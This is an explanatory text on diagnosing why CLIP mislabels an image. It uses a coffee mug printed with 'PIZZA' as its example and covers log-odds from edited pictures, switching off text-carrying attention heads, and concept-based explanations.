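| Whole logo covered | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.181 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Letters erased, logo blank | 0.228 | 0.254 | 0.181 | −2.6 | +4.7 |
| "DROBU" in place of "PIZZA" | 0.231 | 0.247 | 0.182 | −1.6 | +4.9 |
| "GUITAR" in place of "PIZZA" | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.180 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| Letters mirrored | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.181 | −1.1 | +5.7 |
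| Logo blank, office background | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.180 | −4.7 | +3.0 |

The log-odds of pizza over coffee mug determine which of the two labels ranks higher, but they mix two effects. Erasing the letters lowers them by 5.1. Of this, 4.2 comes from the fall in pizza's similarity and 0.9 from the rise in the mug's. The comparison with "umbrella" isolates the effect on pizza better. If c is a similarity before the edit, c′ the same similarity afterwards, i the odd label and u the comparison label, the effect of whatever the edit removed is

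E = s[(c_i − c_u) − (c′_i − c′_u)]

For the letters, E is 9.0 − 4.7 = 4.3, so they multiplied the odds of pizza over umbrella by about 74. The patch elsewhere on the mug changed the same log-odds by only 0.1, so adding a patch had little effect in itself.

The nonsense string gives the label "pizza" almost the same result as a blank logo, so lettering in general isn't the cause. If writing "GUITAR" on the mug raises the similarity of the label "guitar" from 0.176 to 0.258, the model is responding to whichever word is written there. Mirroring the word removes less of the effect than erasing it does, perhaps because A and I look the same in a mirror.

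Covering the whole logo lowers the log-odds by 0.6 more than erasing the letters, so the logo's colours or shape also contribute a little. Moving the mug with the blank logo to an office lowers the log-odds by another 1.7, which suggests that the café setting contributes too. Part of the remaining 3.0 could come from a general advantage of the label "pizza", which the user can check by averaging each label's similarity over unrelated images.

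The user could also add the label "baked dough with tomato and cheese", which shares no word with the logo. Suppose its similarity is 0.236 for the unedited picture and 0.222 with the letters erased. E is then 1.5, compared with 4.3 for "pizza". The written word seems to raise the similarity of a label that shares only its meaning, but it has a much larger effect on the label that repeats it. However, a long description's similarity might vary less from picture to picture, so the user would also need to compare the two labels on photographs of real pizzas.

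### Why log-odds are better evidence than ranks

A rank changes only when one label overtakes another. Among the three labels in the invented table, pizza comes second whether the user erases the letters, replaces them with nonsense or mirrors them, but the log-odds show that these edits had effects of different sizes. An edit can also leave the rank unchanged. If the mug's similarity had been 0.290 throughout, pizza would have ranked second both before and after the user erased the letters, even though erasing them would have changed its score by as much as it does in the table.

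Percentages are less coarse than ranks, but the size of a change in percentage depends on the starting point. An increase of 2 in the log-odds of a label against all the others takes it from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on the inside of language models, prefers differences in log-odds for this reason. It adds that rank and accuracy suit a final check of whether the model gets the answer right. Someone who wants to know whether an app will mislabel mugs should therefore report how often the top label changed, as well as the average E.

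### Choosing the pictures

A single picture can't show how often a cause operates, and people tend to pick the pictures where it operates most clearly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* warns that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking even when nobody intends it. Readers can rarely detect this afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of the form "the answer would have been different if this had changed", which is the kind an edited picture provides. It finds that selective reporting can look the same as ordinary variation, even to outsiders with good access to the process. Repeating the stated procedure doesn't help much, because it can't reveal which examples the researchers left out. The paper recommends deciding in advance how to choose and report examples.

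A suitable rule for choosing pictures might be "every picture in this folder in which a text-recognition program finds a word from the label set". A rule such as "every picture with a surprising top label" is worse because it selects pictures in which the odd label happened to score unusually high, and almost any edit will tend to lower that score. Comparing the results with those of the irrelevant edit helps, since that edit should cause a similar drop.

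Each picture gives one value of E for the relevant edit and one for the irrelevant edit, and the difference between them is the evidence. The average difference across pictures shows the typical effect, and the spread shows whether a few pictures account for most of it. SCAM's matched photographs provide over a thousand ready-made comparisons between a written word and a blank note.

### Switching off the parts that carry text

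Edits show that a word affects the scores but not how. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect inside image encoders that are vision transformers. These encoders keep one vector for each patch of the picture and one more, the class token, which becomes the image vector at the end. In each layer, a dozen or more attention heads move information between these vectors, and each head's attention weights determine how much it takes from each patch.

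The team wrote misleading class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained linear probes on the class token after every layer of five OpenCLIP models. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the written word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network to more than 99% at the end. The increases came from the attention heads, so the team looked there for the parts responsible.

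1. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches went to the ones with text.
2. They ranked the heads by this share and tried switching them off one at a time, starting with the highest. Switching a head off sets its contribution to the class token to zero and leaves the patch vectors alone.
3. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
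4. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

This method selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in each of the others. In a separate experiment, the team changed how much attention these heads gave to the class token itself instead of the patches. Less attention to the patches weakened the attacks, and more attention strengthened them, which is good evidence that the heads carry the word's influence.

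Switching off the heads raised accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model, and on 180 real photographs with handwritten notes by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by less than one point. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.74 points, for one model identifying types of aircraft. The models also became much worse at reading, and their accuracy at picking the word shown in a picture from a list fell by about 8 to 30 points.

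Hufe and colleagues got even better results with a simple edit, using a text detector to find the writing in each picture and then blurring it. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on the ImageNet photographs that contain misleading words.

| Model | Unchanged | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% |
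| ViT-G | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% |

For ViT-G, switching off the heads recovered only about two thirds as much accuracy as blurring did. Some of the word's influence in that model probably passes through heads that the search left on. Blurring is therefore a simpler and more complete way to test whether writing caused an odd label. Switching off heads also helps explain how the writing reaches the image vector.

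The attention of one head in the smallest model may also reveal writing that the user hasn't noticed. This head gave more attention to the image patches when a picture contained text. The ordinary ImageNet photographs to which it gave unusually high attention contained watermarks, copyright tags and similar text. High attention from this head on a puzzling photograph would be a reason to look again for small print before testing other causes.

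### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, criticise *Dyslexify*, by Hufe and colleagues, on the grounds that a head may give a patch a lot of attention without passing on anything about the writing in it. This criticism applies more to the initial ranking of heads than to the final selection, since Hufe and colleagues kept a head switched off only if accuracy improved. However, their search needs labelled pictures. Liu and colleagues instead examine what each head passes on.

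They built a dictionary of components for every head in the last fifth of the layers, much as Dreyer and colleagues did for the image encoder's output. They then calculated two scores for each component and averaged them over the head.

The clarity score measures how similar the pictures are that activate a component most strongly. If v_1 to v_N are the image vectors of those pictures, scaled to length one, it is the average similarity over all pairs:

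clarity = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} v_i·v_j

A component for Siamese cats gets a high clarity score because its pictures all show similar cats, while a component for lettering gets a low one because a shop sign, a book cover and a watermarked landscape have little in common except the text. Liu and colleagues selected the heads whose clarity was more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer.

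The text-attribution score uses pictures with a strip of text along one side, so the program knows which patches contain writing. For each patch, it calculates how much the component's activation would grow if the head paid slightly more attention to that patch, and it ignores negative values. If T is the average over the patches with text and O the average over the other patches, the score is

text attribution = T / (T + O)

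A score near 1 means the component depends mostly on the strip of text, and a score of 0.5 means text patches and other patches matter equally. The team used a small labelled sample to choose the cut-off for text attribution, so only the clarity method works without labels.

The researchers suppressed the selected heads by directing all of the class token's attention back to itself. The accuracies are averages over five OpenCLIP models, and the last three columns are for image sets with misleading words in the pictures.

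| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads with low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 46.9%" is in percentage points and is the best single result. It comes from the clarity method with a ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling pictures, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The stated accuracy loss of up to about 1% on ordinary pictures is an average over the five models. The largest, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points with the clarity method. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large for the picture reduced this loss to 0.4 points but also lost some of the gains.

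Liu and colleagues also ran the equivalent of an irrelevant edit by suppressing 20 random sets of heads in each model, with the same number of heads and from the same layers. The average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. The choice of heads matters, because suppressing the low-clarity heads gave higher accuracy than even the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14.

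The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. When the team replaced the words in the strip with scrambled letter shapes, the text-attribution score ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, a blank or solid strip also gave a fairly similar ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general. If suppressing the heads removes "pizza" from the top of a list, the model may have read the word, but the user still needs to try the nonsense string to rule out an effect of lettering in general.

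A text component can get a misleadingly high clarity score if the same few words keep appearing in the collection, because CLIP gives pictures with the same written word similar vectors. With only five different words added to the pictures, the score no longer predicted which heads mattered in ViT-H/14.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that, to be testable, a claim about a model's internal failures needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. The heads partly meet this standard. Retraining the dictionaries for ViT-B/16 from different random starting points barely changed the ranking of its heads, and suppressing the selected heads helped in all five models. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since the clarity method's gain on the PAINT pictures ranged from 6 to 25 points.

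### Explaining a score through concepts

Both head studies looked for one known cause, text embedded in the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EZPC, which divides any label's score among thousands of short descriptions, or concepts, such as "has feathers" or "made of metal". A language model wrote these concepts from the class names.

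EZPC gives each concept j a direction a_j, which starts as the concept's text vector. If v is the image vector and t_k the text vector of label k, the new score is

score(k) = Σ_j (v·a_j)(t_k·a_j)

A concept contributes a lot when it matches both the picture and the label. Training adjusts the directions to keep the percentages from the new scores close to CLIP's and each direction close to its original text vector. These goals conflict, and when Ozdemir and colleagues gave much more weight to matching CLIP's percentages, accuracy rose slightly but unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations.

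For a picture labelled "sea", the leading concepts included a beach and reefs, but also a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was in the picture. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts reflect the class rather than the image. The formula suggests this happens because the factor t_k·a_j is the same for every picture with that label, so a concept closely tied to "sea" can rank high even if the picture matches it only moderately.

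Comparing two labels would reduce this problem. Concept j contributes (v·a_j)(t_i·a_j − t_k·a_j) to the gap between labels i and k. If the concept "hammock" adds 0.030 to the score of "sea" and 0.028 to that of "beach", it accounts for only 0.002 of the gap between them. EZPC's published explanations cover one label at a time, but for a ranked list it is usually more useful to explain why one label scored higher than another.

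The explanations also apply to EZPC's scores, not directly to CLIP's. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the two methods chose the same top label for 92.9% of pictures with 100 ImageNet classes and 72.4% with all 1,000. Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.90 for CLIP's 50 highest-ranked labels with 100 classes. With 1,000 classes it was 0.54, which means that roughly a quarter of all pairs of labels were in the opposite order. Anyone using EZPC to explain a lower-ranked label should therefore first check that it ranks the relevant labels as CLIP does.

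Ozdemir and colleagues tested the explanations by removing concepts from EZPC's sum. Removing the ten with the largest contributions changed the top label for 16.9% of pictures, while removing ten random ones changed it for 1.4%. This confirms that a few concepts can decide EZPC's answer. Ozdemir and colleagues also take it as evidence that CLIP itself uses these concepts, but the test only removes terms from EZPC's formula, where removing the largest terms is bound to lower the score more than removing random ones. Testing CLIP would require editing the picture, for example by removing the beach, and measuring CLIP's own scores.

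### When the two kinds of evidence disagree

Suppose erasing "PIZZA" lowers the log-odds considerably, but suppressing the text heads hardly changes them. If editing the irrelevant patch has no effect, the erasure is better evidence than the suppression, because the word may reach the image vector through other heads. The ViT-G results make this a realistic possibility.

If suppressing the heads lowers "pizza" but erasing the word does not, the picture may contain other writing, such as a menu in the background, or the heads may respond to something besides text. Blurring all the writing would distinguish between these. If "pizza" stays high afterwards, the heads probably carry other information that favours the label.

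Probe results can also differ from the ranking. Hufe and colleagues' probes identified the written word almost every time, but the largest model ranked the correct object first for 61.9% of the same kind of pictures.

Concept-based explanations can also mislead by naming something that isn't in the image. If the word "PIZZA" on the mug moves the image vector towards pizza, EZPC may list "melted cheese" as a reason for the label. Someone who saw only that explanation would look for food in the picture. Erasing the letters would show that the label came from the word. EZPC could not have listed writing as a reason unless its set of concepts included it.
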